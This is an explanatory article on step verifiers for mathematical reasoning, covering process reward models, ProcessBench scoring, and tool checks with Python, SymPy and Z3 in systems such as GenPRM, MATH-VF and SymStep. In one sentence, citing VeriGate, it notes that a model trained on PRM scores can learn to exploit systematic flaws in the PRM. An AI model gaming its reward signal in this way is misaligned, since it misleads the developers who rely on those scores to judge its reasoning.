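# Checking Reasoning Steps with Code Execution and Symbolic Solvers

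## Step verifiers and the tools they can call

A language model usually solves a mathematics problem by writing a chain of short steps that ends in an answer. A step verifier, or critic, is a model that reads such a solution and judges whether each step is correct. Most step verifiers work from the text alone. Some also write and run a tool check, a short program or solver query that tests a claim in the step, and read the output before giving a verdict. Developers use the verdicts to choose among several attempts at the same problem and to reward good steps during training. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes step-level feedback as a central component of both.

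### Why judge the steps as well as the answer

Checking only the final answer misses cases where a model reaches a right answer by wrong reasoning, and when the answer is wrong, it doesn't show where the error occurred. It is simpler than checking the reasoning, though, because on most benchmark problems a script can compare the answer with a key, and no comparable script exists for the steps.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) compared models supervised on final answers with models supervised on reasoning steps, using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The two groups got about as many final answers wrong, but they differed in how often a correct answer came with faulty reasoning. Human annotators checked solutions with correct final answers and found at least one wrong step in 12.4% of those from the best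 model trained directly on final answers with reinforcement learning, against 3.8% for the best model trained on steps. These estimates are noisy because they rest on 200 solutions per model and the annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if only errors marked by both raters count, and rises to 22.8% if errors marked by either rater count.

When Uesato and colleagues rewarded a model with the scores of a verifier trained only on final-answer labels, the rate of flawed reasoning fell to 5.5%, closing much of the gap. A verifier that learns to predict whether an answer is right apparently also learns something about the steps.

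In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to harder problems. They paid people to label 800,000 individual steps and used the labels to train a process reward model (PRM), a step verifier that scores each step. An outcome reward model scores only the solution as a whole. They compared the two using Best-of-N, which means sampling N solutions to a problem, keeping the one the verifier scores highest, and checking whether its answer is right. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with N at 100, the PRM picked a right answer for 72.9% of the problems and the outcome model for 63.8%. Majority voting, which needs no verifier and takes the most common final answer among the samples, reached 61.3%. The two reward models were trained on different data, so this is not a clean test, but the PRM also did better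 in a smaller experiment where only the form of supervision varied.

Solutions with correct final answers contain wrong steps more often as problems get harder. In *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians with doctoral-level training read solutions by open models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K and 51.8% did on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and these percentages may well not hold for stronger ones, but error rates rose with difficulty for every model tested.

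### A score or a critique

The PRM of Lightman and colleagues makes a single prediction at the end of each step, the probability that the step is correct, and reads the whole solution in one pass. With $x$ for the problem and $s_{1:t}$ for the steps so far, the score of step $t$ is

$$r_t = P(\text{correct} \mid x, s_{1:t}).$$

Multiplying the step scores gives a score for ranking whole solutions. Three steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give about 0.41, so a single doubtful step can leave a solution with a low score.

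A generative PRM writes a critique before it scores. The critique is the verifier's reasoning in words about the step: what the step claims, whether it follows, where it might fail. With $v_t$ for the critique, the score becomes

$$r_t = P(\text{Yes} \mid x, s_{1:t}, v_t),$$

where the model first generates $v_t$ and then answers Yes or No to the question whether the step is correct. *ScalePRM* (2025) sets the formats side by side: one verifier gives a bare verdict on each step, another writes a rationale before each verdict. The word "generative" is a trap here. In *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) it means a model that predicts a special token for "no error", with no critique at all. Here a generative PRM always writes one.

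Writing a critique takes computation, often a great deal, but it lets a person read the reason for a verdict and lets the verifier include a program in its reasoning.

### ProcessBench and its F1

Best-of-N is an indirect test of a verifier, because the result also depends on the model that wrote the solutions. If none of the N samples is right, no verifier can pick a right one. Zheng and colleagues therefore built ProcessBench to test the verifier alone. The verifier gets a problem and a solution cut into numbered steps, and must name the first wrong step or say that there is none. Only the first error counts, because whether later steps are wrong is debatable. If step 3 finds $x = 2$ where it should find 3, step 4 may be correct algebra on a wrong number.

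The benchmark has 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to problems from four datasets: 400 from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH (competition problems), OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both mostly of Olympiad difficulty). Three annotators read each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded a solution if no three annotators agreed on the same step. This removed about 30% of the material, presumably including many of the hardest cases.

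ProcessBench's instructions to annotators describe four kinds of error: mathematical (a wrong calculation or a misapplied formula), logical (an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption), conceptual (a misunderstanding of the problem or of a concept) and completeness (a missing condition or justification that the solution needs). The annotators marked only the error's location, not its kind, so one cannot tell from ProcessBench alone which kinds a verifier misses.

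Scoring uses two accuracies. One is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier names the right step, the other the share of error-free solutions that it passes. The F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

Zheng and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small general model, to act as a critic. On the GSM8K subset, it located 15.5% of the errors and passed 100% of the clean solutions. The ordinary average of those figures is 57.75, which is high for a critic that approves nearly everything. The F1 is only 26.8 (2 × 15.5 × 100 / 115.5) because it penalizes a low score on either measure. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct located 44.4% of the errors but passed only 6.2% of the clean solutions, for an F1 of 10.9. Papers usually report the plain average of the F1 scores on the four subsets.

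On that average, the best PRM that Zheng and colleagues tested scored 56.5. It was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. Some general models that wrote a critique first scored much higher, with QwQ-32B-Preview at 71.5 and OpenAI's o1-mini at 87.9. But the small Qwen critic above averaged 19.9, so writing a critique does not help a model that cannot yet write a good one.

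*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on the same problems. The version trained to answer Yes or No directly averaged 60.0, while the version trained with critiques and code added to the examples averaged 75.2.

Critiques also allow majority voting over verifications instead of answers. A score-only PRM gives a step the same score every time, but a generative PRM can write eight different critiques of it. Zhao and colleagues average the eight resulting scores and accept the step if the mean reaches 0.5. They call this Maj@8, and a single verification Pass@1. Voting improved their verifier's result from 75.2 to 80.5 but took eight times the compute.

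### Three tools, and who does what

One solution in ProcessBench contains an error that a tool could catch. The problem is to find a whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 with $\cos n° = \cos 568°$. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get 208°. It then replaces $\cos 208°$ with $\cos(-28°)$, using the false identity $\cos\theta = \cos(180° - \theta)$, which is missing a minus sign. This error leads toward an answer of 28 instead of the correct 152.

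A verifier with a Python interpreter could write two lines of code that evaluate both sides. The interpreter runs the code and returns execution feedback, which is whatever the program prints, or an error message if it crashes. Here the feedback would be −0.883 and 0.883, so the step fails.

A computer algebra system manipulates formulas exactly instead of computing decimals. It keeps 1/3 as 1/3, and it can often show that two expressions agree for every value of a variable, whereas a numerical test tries only a few values. The usual choice is SymPy, a Python library, so a verifier with a Python interpreter typically has SymPy too. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) made early, modest use of SymPy, re-evaluating the formulas in the GSM8K solutions to confirm that the results were close to the recorded values.

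An SMT solver, such as Z3, determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once, so a verifier can use one to check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes FOVER, a project that uses Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle to label steps as right or wrong for training PRMs.

With all of these tools, the language model translates the step into code or constraints, the tool executes them, and the language model decides what the result means for the step. Only the execution is exact, in that the output follows from the program by fixed rules (decimal rounding aside), so a check is only as good as the translation that produced it. If the verifier of the cosine solution had written a program to confirm that 180 − 208 = −28, the interpreter would have correctly printed True, and the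 false identity would still have passed because the program tested only the subtraction.

Exact checks still matter because a PRM is a learned model with faults of its own. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on PRM scores can learn to exploit systematic flaws in the PRM without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a programmatic check as "checked rather than predicted". Its checks test the declared types of program components, which already provide a specification, whereas a verifier for an English-language solution has to supply the specification for each step.

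Models can catch some arithmetic slips without a tool. For example, QwQ-32B-Preview caught the false cosine identity by trying θ = 30° and noticing that the two sides had opposite signs.

### From calculators to critics

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced GSM8K, gave its models a calculator, the earliest precursor of the tool check. Whenever a model wrote a calculation in special brackets, Python evaluated it and replaced the number after the equals sign with the result. This corrected arithmetic as the model wrote, but did not check whether the model had chosen the right calculation.

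In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), a model answers a question, uses a tool to check its own answer, writes a critique, revises, and repeats. For mathematics, the answer was a whole Python program, and the feedback was its error message or final value. On GSM8K, this loop raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 72.5% to 78.2%. ChatGPT still reached 77.0% without the interpreter's output, so most of the gain came from a second look. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, rose from 70.1% to 72.2% with the interpreter but fell to 68.3% without it. On factual questions, where the tool was a search engine, most of the gain came from the tool for both models. The paper's general conclusion that outside feedback is crucial fits the factual questions better than ChatGPT's GSM8K results.

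Three months later Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification*, asked a version of GPT-4 that could already run Python to check its answers by writing more code. Each check ended in True, False or Uncertain, and the model tried again after a False. On MATH the model scored 69.7% with no check, 69.3% when it checked its answers in words, and 73.5% when it checked them in code. Checking in words did not help, which is at odds with the ChatGPT result of Gou and colleagues. One possible reason is that GPT-4 was already correcting itself from code output as it solved each problem, which left little for a check in words to improve. The gain from checking in code ranged from 8.4 points in number theory to 0.2 in prealgebra.

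Zhou and colleagues then sampled sixteen solutions per problem and took a vote that gave more weight to solutions that had passed their check, scoring 84.3%. In their abstract, they compare this with 53.9% for an earlier prompting method on GPT-4 without code, so the reported gain combines the effects of the interpreter, the check and the voting, with the check alone accounting for 3.85 points.

Both 2023 systems relied on prompts and checked a finished program or a final answer. GenPRM (2025) applied the tool check to each step and made it part of the verifier's training. For each step, the model writes a critique and a program, receives the execution feedback, and then gives its score. Zhao and colleagues trained it on 23,000 examples. In their April 2025 comparison, the 7-billion-parameter version with Maj@8 scored 80.5 on ProcessBench, against 78.3 for the strongest earlier PRM, a model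 ten times its size. At Pass@1, GenPRM scored fifteen points higher than a score-only version, but the code cannot explain the whole gap because the score-only version also lacked the critique.

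## From reasoning step to program to verdict

GenPRM reads a solution one step at a time, and each step goes through the same cycle of critique, program, execution feedback and score.

A made-up problem is enough to follow the whole cycle. A coat costs $240. The shop takes 15% off and then adds 8% sales tax to the reduced price. What does the customer pay? Suppose a model answers in three steps:

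1. 15% of 240 is 36, so the reduced price is 240 − 36 = 204.
2. Adding 8% tax multiplies the price by 1.08, so the total is 204 × 1.08 = 221.32.
3. The customer pays $221.32.

Step 1 is right. Step 2 uses the right method but gives 204 × 1.08 as 221.32 instead of 220.32, and step 3 repeats the wrong number. The error is easy to miss because 221.32 is about the right size and has the right cents.

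### What the model has in front of it

The Hugging Face model card for the 7-billion-parameter version of GenPRM shows the input for a first step. A standing instruction tells the model that it is a math teacher who must "review and critique the paragraphs in solution step by step". The first message contains the problem and the first step. Later steps follow one at a time, and the model's earlier critiques, programs and outputs stay in its context.

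When GenPRM judges step 2 of the price solution, its input contains the problem, steps 1 and 2, its own critique and program for step 1, and that program's output, 204.0. The input does not include an answer key or step 3. On ProcessBench, a general model used as a critic usually reads the whole solution before it names the first wrong step, so it can work backwards from an absurd final answer. GenPRM cannot do this, but it can judge an unfinished solution.

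The sample problem on the card is to find the sum of all possible values of $g(8)$, given $f(x) = x^2 - 7x + 18$ and $g(f(x)) = 2x + 3$. The sample's first step only restates the two functions, so a program has almost nothing to test until later steps. To find $g(8)$, a solver sets $f(x) = 8$, which gives $x^2 - 7x + 10 = 0$ and so $x = 2$ or $x = 5$. The values of $g(8)$ are then 7 and 13, and their sum is 20. A program can put 2 and 5 into $x^2 - 7x + 18$ and print 8 both times. This confirms that both numbers solve the equation, but not that they are the only solutions. The critique can rule out others by noting that a quadratic has at most two roots.

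### Critique, program, output

In the format that Zhao and colleagues use, the critique comes first, between a pair of tags named "analyze". For step 2 of the price solution it might read:

> The paragraph applies the tax to the reduced price, 204, as the problem asks. An 8% increase means multiplying by 1.08, and 204 × 1.08 = 221.32. The paragraph appears to be correct.

The first half of this critique is useful because it rules out the mistake of taxing the original $240, which someone could make by misreading the problem. The second half just copies the claimed product, which a model can do without multiplying anything.

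The program follows, between tags named "verify":

```python
price = 240
reduced = price * (1 - 0.15)
total = reduced * (1 + 0.08)
claimed = 221.32
print(round(reduced, 2))
print(round(total, 2))
print(abs(total - claimed) < 0.005)
```

The program recomputes the total from the numbers in the problem and compares it with the total given in the step, allowing a difference of up to half a cent. Python stores most decimals approximately and computes 204 × 1.08 as 220.32000000000002, so a test for exact equality would fail a step that gave the right total.

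The program also starts from 240 instead of taking 204 from step 1, so it tests the discount again. If step 1 had wrongly given 206 and step 2 had correctly multiplied 206 by 1.08, the program would still print False for step 2. Printing the reduced price on its own line lets the verifier see whether the error began in step 1.

Here the interpreter prints:

```text
204.0
220.32
False
```

These three lines go into the context after the program, under a label that marks them as code output. The model then writes its judgement in a final pair of tags, and given this output it should write No. If it gives Yes a probability of 0.03, the step's score is 0.03.

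In this example, the critique and the program's output disagree, and the verdict should follow the output. Zhao and colleagues used a larger model to write GenPRM's training examples, and found that it could correct itself when it was given an output that contradicted its first analysis. But nothing forces GenPRM to follow the output. It receives the word False as text, just as it receives its own critique, and can still answer Yes. This is useful when the program has a bug, but harmful when GenPRM follows a fluent critique over a correct calculation.

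Whoever runs the verifier has to supply the interpreter. The software must stop the model at the end of the program, run the code, insert the output and let the model continue. The sample script on the GenPRM card only requests up to 8,192 tokens in a single call and prints the response, so it never runs the program. A developer who copies the script unchanged may get a verdict based on output the model made up.

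### The score as a formula

Without code, the score is the one already given for a generative PRM, with the critiques of the earlier steps as a further input:

$$\hat r_t = P(\text{Yes} \mid x, s_{1:t}, v_{1:t-1}, v_t), \qquad v_t \sim P(\cdot \mid x, s_{1:t}, v_{1:t-1}).$$

Here $v_t$ is the critique of the current step, and $v_{1:t-1}$ are the critiques of the earlier steps. The sign $\sim$ means that the model samples $v_t$, so a second run will usually produce a different critique. The hat on $\hat r_t$ marks the score as the model's prediction rather than the step's true label. Zhao and colleagues write the same inputs with one symbol for the problem plus the earlier steps and another for the current step.

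Running code adds one more kind of term:

$$\hat r_t = P(\text{Yes} \mid x, s_{1:t}, v_{1:t-1}, f_{1:t-1}, v_t, f_t), \qquad v_t \sim P(\cdot \mid x, s_{1:t}, v_{1:t-1}, f_{1:t-1}).$$

The new symbol $f_t$ is the execution feedback for the current step, and $f_{1:t-1}$ is the feedback for the earlier ones. $v_t$ now includes the program as well as the critique. For step 2 of the price solution, $f_1$ is the line 204.0, $v_2$ is the critique and program shown above, and $f_2$ is the three printed lines.

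The model samples $v_t$ conditioned on the earlier feedback but not on $f_t$, which does not exist until the interpreter has run. A step's output can therefore inform the verdict on that step and the critiques of later steps, but not that step's critique. When GenPRM reaches step 3, it has the output 220.32 in its context and can detect that the final answer repeats a number it has already rejected.

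GenPRM can also work without the program, because tags separate its stages. If the software stops the model after the critique and asks for the verdict, the first formula gives the score. Zhao and colleagues use this option to measure what each stage contributes.

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues used GenPRM as a critic whose comments go back to the model that wrote the solution, which then tries again. They passed on only the text between the analyze tags, and only for steps judged wrong. In the price example, the model would receive the mistaken claim that the multiplication is correct, because the correction came only with the program's output. Passing on the output too would avoid this. The method did help on average. According to the GenPRM card, after three rounds of revision the models that wrote the solutions had improved 3.4 times as much as they did with comments from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B,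 the model from which the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM was trained.

### Averaging several verifications

Because the model samples each critique, a single score depends partly on luck. One critique of step 2 might work out 204 × 0.08 = 16.32 and find the error before any code runs, while another might approve the product and then write a program that tests only the discount. Majority voting averages over such differences, and for $N$ verifications of a step the score is

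$$\hat r_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(\text{Yes} \mid x, s_{1:t}, v^i_{1:t-1}, f^i_{1:t-1}, v^i_t, f^i_t).$$

The superscript $i$ numbers the verifications. It also appears on the earlier critiques and outputs, so each verification has its own history. With Maj@8, GenPRM therefore verifies the solution eight separate times and averages the scores at each step. An error in one verification at step 1 can affect that verification at step 2, but not the other seven. Without code, the formula is the same with the $f$ terms left out.

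Suppose that six of the eight readings of step 2 find the error and give scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.01, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.03, while the other two miss it and give 0.97 and 0.95. The mean score is 0.26, which is below the 0.5 threshold, so GenPRM rejects the step. On ProcessBench, the verifier reports the first step below the threshold as the place where the solution goes wrong.

Zhao and colleagues call this majority voting, but it averages the readings instead of counting votes. Five readings of 0.55 and three of 0.05 have a mean of 0.36, so the step fails although five of the eight are closer to Yes than to No. When every reading is close to 0 or 1, averaging and counting give the same verdict except in a tie.

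How much this helps depends on whether the readings make different mistakes. If each reading had a one-in-five chance of misjudging a step, independently of the others, at least four of the eight would be wrong only about 6% of the time. But all eight come from the same model, and if it misunderstands a theorem, it will probably do so in most of its readings. It may then write the same mistaken program each time, and averaging does little to correct a repeated error.

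### The ProcessBench scores

The 2025 scores below are average F1 scores on ProcessBench for GenPRM and other verifiers of that time. Zhao and colleagues trained GenPRM in three sizes, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, on the same examples. Their abstract compares it with a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B from Alibaba's Qwen team, which was the strongest earlier PRM and scores steps without writing a critique.

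| Verifier | Pass@1 | Maj@8 |
|---|---|---|
| GenPRM-1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM-7B | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM-32B | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | – |

With a single verification per step, none of the three GenPRM models beats the 72-billion-parameter model, though the largest comes within a point of it. With eight, both the 7B and 32B versions beat it. The abstract also claims that the smallest GenPRM outperforms GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, and this too is true only with eight verifications. The small model scored 57.3 with one verification and 63.4 with eight, while GPT-4o scored 61.9.

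Comparing the models by size makes GenPRM look somewhat more efficient than it is. GenPRM-7B has a tenth of the Qwen model's parameters, but at Maj@8 it writes eight critiques and eight programs for every step, while the Qwen model generates no text. GenPRM also trained on fewer examples, 23,000 against the Qwen model's roughly 344,000, but each of its examples includes a critique and a program written by a strong reasoning model, and so contains more information to learn from than a label alone.

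Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters adds 17.9 points of F1 at Pass@1, but going from 7 to 32 billion adds only 2.4. Voting over eight readings adds 6.1 points to the 1.5B model, 5.3 to the 7B and 5.0 to the 32B. For the 7B model, that closes about a fifth of the gap between 75.2 and a perfect score. F1 on whole solutions does not translate directly into error rates on single steps, but such a small gain suggests that many of GenPRM's mistakes recur from one reading to the next. Some of the rest may be on ProcessBench solutions where the human annotators disagreed.

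Zhao and colleagues report that voting helps more on the harder problems, and that GenPRM's lead over earlier PRMs comes mainly from locating errors and less from accepting error-free solutions.

The paper appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in March 2026. The formulas and GenPRM's scores are unchanged from the 2025 version. The AAAI version gives only average F1 scores in its main table and leaves the detailed results, prompts and worked cases to the longer version. It also adds QwQ-32B as a baseline, which reaches 83.7. QwQ-32B is the finished release of the preview model that scored 71.5 in the tests of Zheng and colleagues. It is a general reasoning model with no special training as a verifier, yet it scores higher than every version of GenPRM, including the 32B version with code and eight votes. It also wrote GenPRM's training critiques. The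 7B version is the better case for GenPRM, because it comes within about three points of QwQ-32B at less than a quarter of the size.

In the AAAI version, Zhao and colleagues also compare two ways to use a fixed token budget on AMC23, a set of problems from 2023 American school competitions. One is to sample more solutions and take the most common answer, and the other is to use GenPRM to choose among the solutions. Sampling more solutions worked better when the budget was small. When it was large, using the extra tokens for GenPRM's verifications brought bigger gains.

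## Checking algebra and logic with symbolic solvers

The program in the coat example recomputed one number and compared it with the number in the step. Many algebra steps have no such number. They rewrite a formula, solve for a variable or draw a conclusion from earlier lines, and a check has to cover every value the variables can take. Computer algebra systems and SMT solvers can do this for many steps. Proof assistants can do it for more, but they take more effort to use.

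### Testing whether two formulas are equal

Suppose a step rewrites $(x+1)^2$ as $x^2+2x+1$. The usual test is to subtract one side from the other and simplify the difference with SymPy. If the result is 0, the two sides are equal. Python's `==` compares how the two SymPy formulas are built, so it returns False for this correct pair. A verifier that relies on it flags the step as an error.

A result other than 0 doesn't necessarily mean that the expressions differ. SymPy simplifies by trying one rewriting rule after another, and it can miss a simplification to 0. Better rules can't eliminate this problem, because Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide, for every formula built from a few ordinary elements such as sine, the exponential and the absolute value, whether it equals zero everywhere.

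When simplification fails, a verifier can substitute numbers. A single point where the two sides clearly differ disproves the step, provided that the problem allows that value. Agreement is weaker evidence. The false identity $x^3+11x = 6x^2+6$ holds at $x = 1$, 2 and 3 but fails at 4, where the sides are 108 and 102. Four points would settle this case, because a cubic equation that is not always true has at most three solutions. Comparing decimals adds a second risk. $\sqrt2+\sqrt3$ and $\pi$ differ by less than 0.005, so the half-cent tolerance from the coat example would accept them as equal.

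An equivalence check therefore has three outcomes. The step holds if the difference between the two sides simplifies to 0, it fails if the sides differ at some permitted value, and otherwise the check is undecided. SymPy's `equals` method returns True, False or None for these outcomes. A script that treats everything except 0 as an error turns undecided cases into false alarms. SymPy also occasionally returns a wrong verdict.

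The outcome can depend on what the verifier declares about the variables. Take the step $\sqrt{x^2} = x$:

```python
from sympy import symbols, sqrt, simplify

x = symbols('x')
print(simplify(sqrt(x**2) - x))

t = symbols('t', nonnegative=True)
print(simplify(sqrt(t**2) - t))
```

This prints:

```text
-x + sqrt(x**2)
0
```

SymPy treats $x$ as a complex number by default, so it does not simplify the first difference to zero. At $x = -3$ the left side is 3 and the right side is −3, so the step fails if $x$ can be negative. If $x$ is the side length of a square, it cannot be negative, and declaring it with `nonnegative=True` lets SymPy simplify the difference to zero. SymPy has no access to the problem statement, so the verifier has to read there that $x$ is a length and declare the assumption. A verifier that tests only positive sample points makes the same assumption without declaring it.

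### Testing whether a conclusion follows

Other steps claim that something follows from what came before. Suppose that a solution has established $a+b=10$ and $a-b=4$ and concludes $a=7$. The conclusion follows if no values of $a$ and $b$ make both premises true and the conclusion false. An SMT solver can search for such values. For premises $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_n$ and conclusion $\psi$,

$$\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_n \models \psi \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \varphi_1\wedge\dots\wedge\varphi_n\wedge\neg\psi \ \text{ is unsatisfiable.}$$

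The sign $\models$ means "entails", $\wedge$ means "and", $\neg$ means "not", and a set of constraints is unsatisfiable if no values meet all of them. In Z3's Python interface the check is short:

```python
from z3 import Reals, Solver

a, b = Reals('a b')
s = Solver()
s.add(a + b == 10, a - b == 4)
s.add(a != 7)
print(s.check())
```

Z3 prints `unsat`, so the step holds. Adding the premises by hand gives $2a = 14$, which contradicts $a \neq 7$.

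If we delete $a-b=4$ and run the program again, Z3 prints `sat` and can supply a counterexample, such as $a=0$ and $b=10$. These values satisfy the only remaining premise, $a+b=10$, but violate the conclusion. A verifier can pass a counterexample back to the model that wrote the solution, which is more useful than a rejection alone.

The third outcome is `unknown`, which Z3 returns when it gives up, as it may on constraints with exponentials or products of whole-number variables.

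The solver checks a step against only the premises in the query. If the verifier omits $a-b=4$, Z3 produces a counterexample to a valid step. The check also fails if an earlier wrong step has added $a=8$, because no values then satisfy the premises and the solver returns `unsat` for any conclusion, including $a=100$. Running the solver once on the premises alone exposes this contradiction.

### MATH-VF

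Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, built MATH-VF, a verifier based on SymPy and Z3. It consists of two prompted language models with no special training. A Formalizer translates the problem and the solution into a formal language, and a Critic then decides whether each conclusion follows from its premises. The experiments use DeepSeek-v3, a large general model, for both.

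The formal language, SimpleMath, is first-order logic (the logic of "for all", "and" and "implies") with extra notation for things like recursive definitions. Each line of a translated solution is a fact, an assumption, a theorem, a definition or a conclusion. Zhou and Zhang chose a language close to ordinary mathematical writing so that a model could learn to translate into it from a few examples. They also let a conclusion skip small steps that a proof assistant would require. By their count, the Formalizer and Critic could formalize and verify more than 90% of the statements in the solutions to MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

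MATH-VF builds a solution graph from the translation, linking each conclusion to the statements it directly depends on. The Critic reads only those linked statements when it checks a conclusion. In the solutions that Zhou and Zhang examined, a conclusion almost never depended on more than four others. For 20 statements, the Critic therefore reads at most about 80, while a critic that rereads everything before each one reads 210 (1 + 2 + … + 20). This shortcut works only if the graph is correct, because a missing link has the same effect as the deleted premise above.

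The Critic reasons in words and calls the tools when it needs them. It does not write solver code itself, but hands a request to another language model that operates the tool. In a worked example in the paper's appendix, the Critic has to decide whether $f < 0$ implies $x^2 < y$, where

$$f = 3^x x^2 - 3^x y - 3^x + x^2 - y - 1.$$

The Critic factors $f$ with the symbolic calculator and gets $(3^x+1)(x^2-y+1)$. The first factor is always positive, so $f<0$ means $x^2-y+1<0$. The Critic then uses the logic solver to check whether $x^2-y+1<0$ and $x^2 \ge y$ can both hold, gets `unsat`, and returns True.

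The method is right, but the verdict is wrong because the second factor should be $x^2-y-1$, as multiplying out confirms. At $x=0$ and $y=0$, $f$ is negative (−2), yet $0<0$ is false. The solver correctly answered a question that contained a wrong sign. SymPy would not normally produce that factorization, so the error probably came from the model that relayed the result or from whoever prepared the example. Multiplying the factors out in SymPy would have caught it.

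On MATH500, Zhou and Zhang measured how often a verifier correctly judged whether a solution contained an error. They compared MATH-VF with the same model acting as a critic without tools, and with a method that has a model translate the whole solution into Coq, a proof assistant. The baseline is the share of solutions that are correct, because a verifier that accepted every solution would reach that accuracy.

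| Model that wrote the solutions | Correct solutions | LLM + Coq | Critic without tools | MATH-VF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v2.5 | 80.2 | 3.9 | 90.6 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 89.5 | 6.8 | 89.5 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 82.6 | 4.6 | 87.9 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 79.3 | 2.2 | 89.3 | 94.3 |

On DeepSeek-v3's solutions, the critic without tools did no better than accepting everything. MATH-VF's score of 95.7 is a real improvement, since it misjudged 4.3% of the solutions while the critic misjudged 10.5%. MATH-VF's lead over the critic ranges from 2.6 to 6.2 points, but that lead includes the effect of the translation and the solution graph as well as the tools.

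The Coq figures are probably pass rates rather than accuracies. A verifier that rejected every solution would score between 10.5 and 20.7 on these sets, well above the figures for Coq, and Zhou and Zhang mention that fewer than 10% of the correct solutions passed Coq. The figures show how rarely a prompted model of that time could write a complete Coq proof, but they are little evidence of how well Coq judges solutions.

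The advantage shrinks when the verifier chooses among eight solutions to each problem. When DeepSeek-v3 wrote the solutions, MATH-VF picked a correct one for 90.5% of problems, against 90.3% for the critic without tools and 89.9% for a majority vote. The largest gap between MATH-VF and the critic without tools was 1.9 points, for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, but a majority vote beat both in that case. MATH-VF did better when it sent its objections back for another attempt. This raised DeepSeek-v3's accuracy from 89.5% to 92.4%, compared with 90.1% for a loop in which DeepSeek-v3 criticized its own work.

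On ProcessBench, MATH-VF averaged an F1 of 74.1, against 78.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the trained PRM that GenPRM also used as its main comparison. MATH-VF scored ten points lower on the grade-school subset (77.2 to 87.3) and about two points higher on OlympiadBench (76.1 to 74.3). Zhou and Zhang emphasize that its scores vary less with difficulty, which they attribute to the small size of each derivation it checks, but much of that consistency comes from its weaker result on the easy problems. Without any training, MATH-VF still came within about four points of a specialized model on average.

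### SymStep

MATH-VF checks a finished solution, while *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) checks each claim as the model makes it. The paper focuses mainly on logic grid puzzles, in which the model must work out from clues who owns which pet and lives in which house. On each turn the model makes one claim in a fixed format, such as that Alice's pet is the cat. A constraint propagator, a small program that tracks the values still possible for every person and attribute, then accepts or rejects the claim.

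If the program accepts "Alice, pet, Cat", it removes the cat from everyone else's list. If that leaves Bob with only one possible pet, it fills in that pet and continues from there. If a claim would leave someone with no possible value, the program rejects it and reports the conflict, and the model tries again. A guided variant, SymStep+G, also gives the undecided entry with the fewest remaining values as a hint about what to work out next.

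The propagator checks whether a claim is compatible with the claims it has already accepted, which is a weaker test than entailment. If the only premise is $a+b=10$, then $a=7$ is compatible, because $b$ could be 3, but it does not follow. In the same way, the program can accept an invented claim about Alice's cat if nothing accepted so far rules it out. Because the lists start with every value possible, this design even allows a first claim to contradict a clue. Usmanova and colleagues state this limit and leave it to the model to base its claims on the clues.

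On 35 of the 1,000 puzzles in ZebraLogicBench, Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, solved 80% with SymStep and 97% with SymStep+G. It solved none when asked for the answer directly or when asked to think step by step.

Those zeros look suspicious. Some of the puzzles have only two houses and three attributes, and the same model, reasoning step by step, solved 13 of 15 problems from a law school admission test. Usmanova and colleagues report that, in a separate comparison, their answer parser failed on the longer answers of Claude Sonnet, a larger model, and produced zeros there too. SymStep's answers don't need parsing because they come directly from the propagator's lists. Parser failures may therefore explain some of the gap between 0% and 97%, so the comparison between the two SymStep versions is more reliable.

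An ablation tested the propagator's contribution on six puzzles, run three times each. The model solved 72% with rejection messages but no hints, and 100% with hints, whether or not it also got the messages. On these puzzles the model mostly got stuck and rarely contradicted itself, so the propagator, a symbolic program, helped more by tracking the remaining values than by checking the model's steps. In the sample transcript, some hints list a single remaining value, which gives the answer away.

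The method did not improve on plain step-by-step reasoning for free-form algebra. On 35 multiple-choice algebra problems from AQUA-RAT, plain step-by-step reasoning scored 89%, SymStep 66% and SymStep+G 89%. Algebra problems lack the one-value-per-person structure that lets the propagator rule out possibilities, so the fixed format adds effort but helps little. On six scheduling puzzles, the hints appeared to hurt, with four solved with them and five without, but the difference is only one puzzle.

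### Types, tolerances and units

In physics and chemistry, a step usually applies a formula to measured quantities, and a program can test whether the numbers and units fit together. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed program to check whether the calculation is valid and a trained PRM to judge whether it was the right calculation to make.

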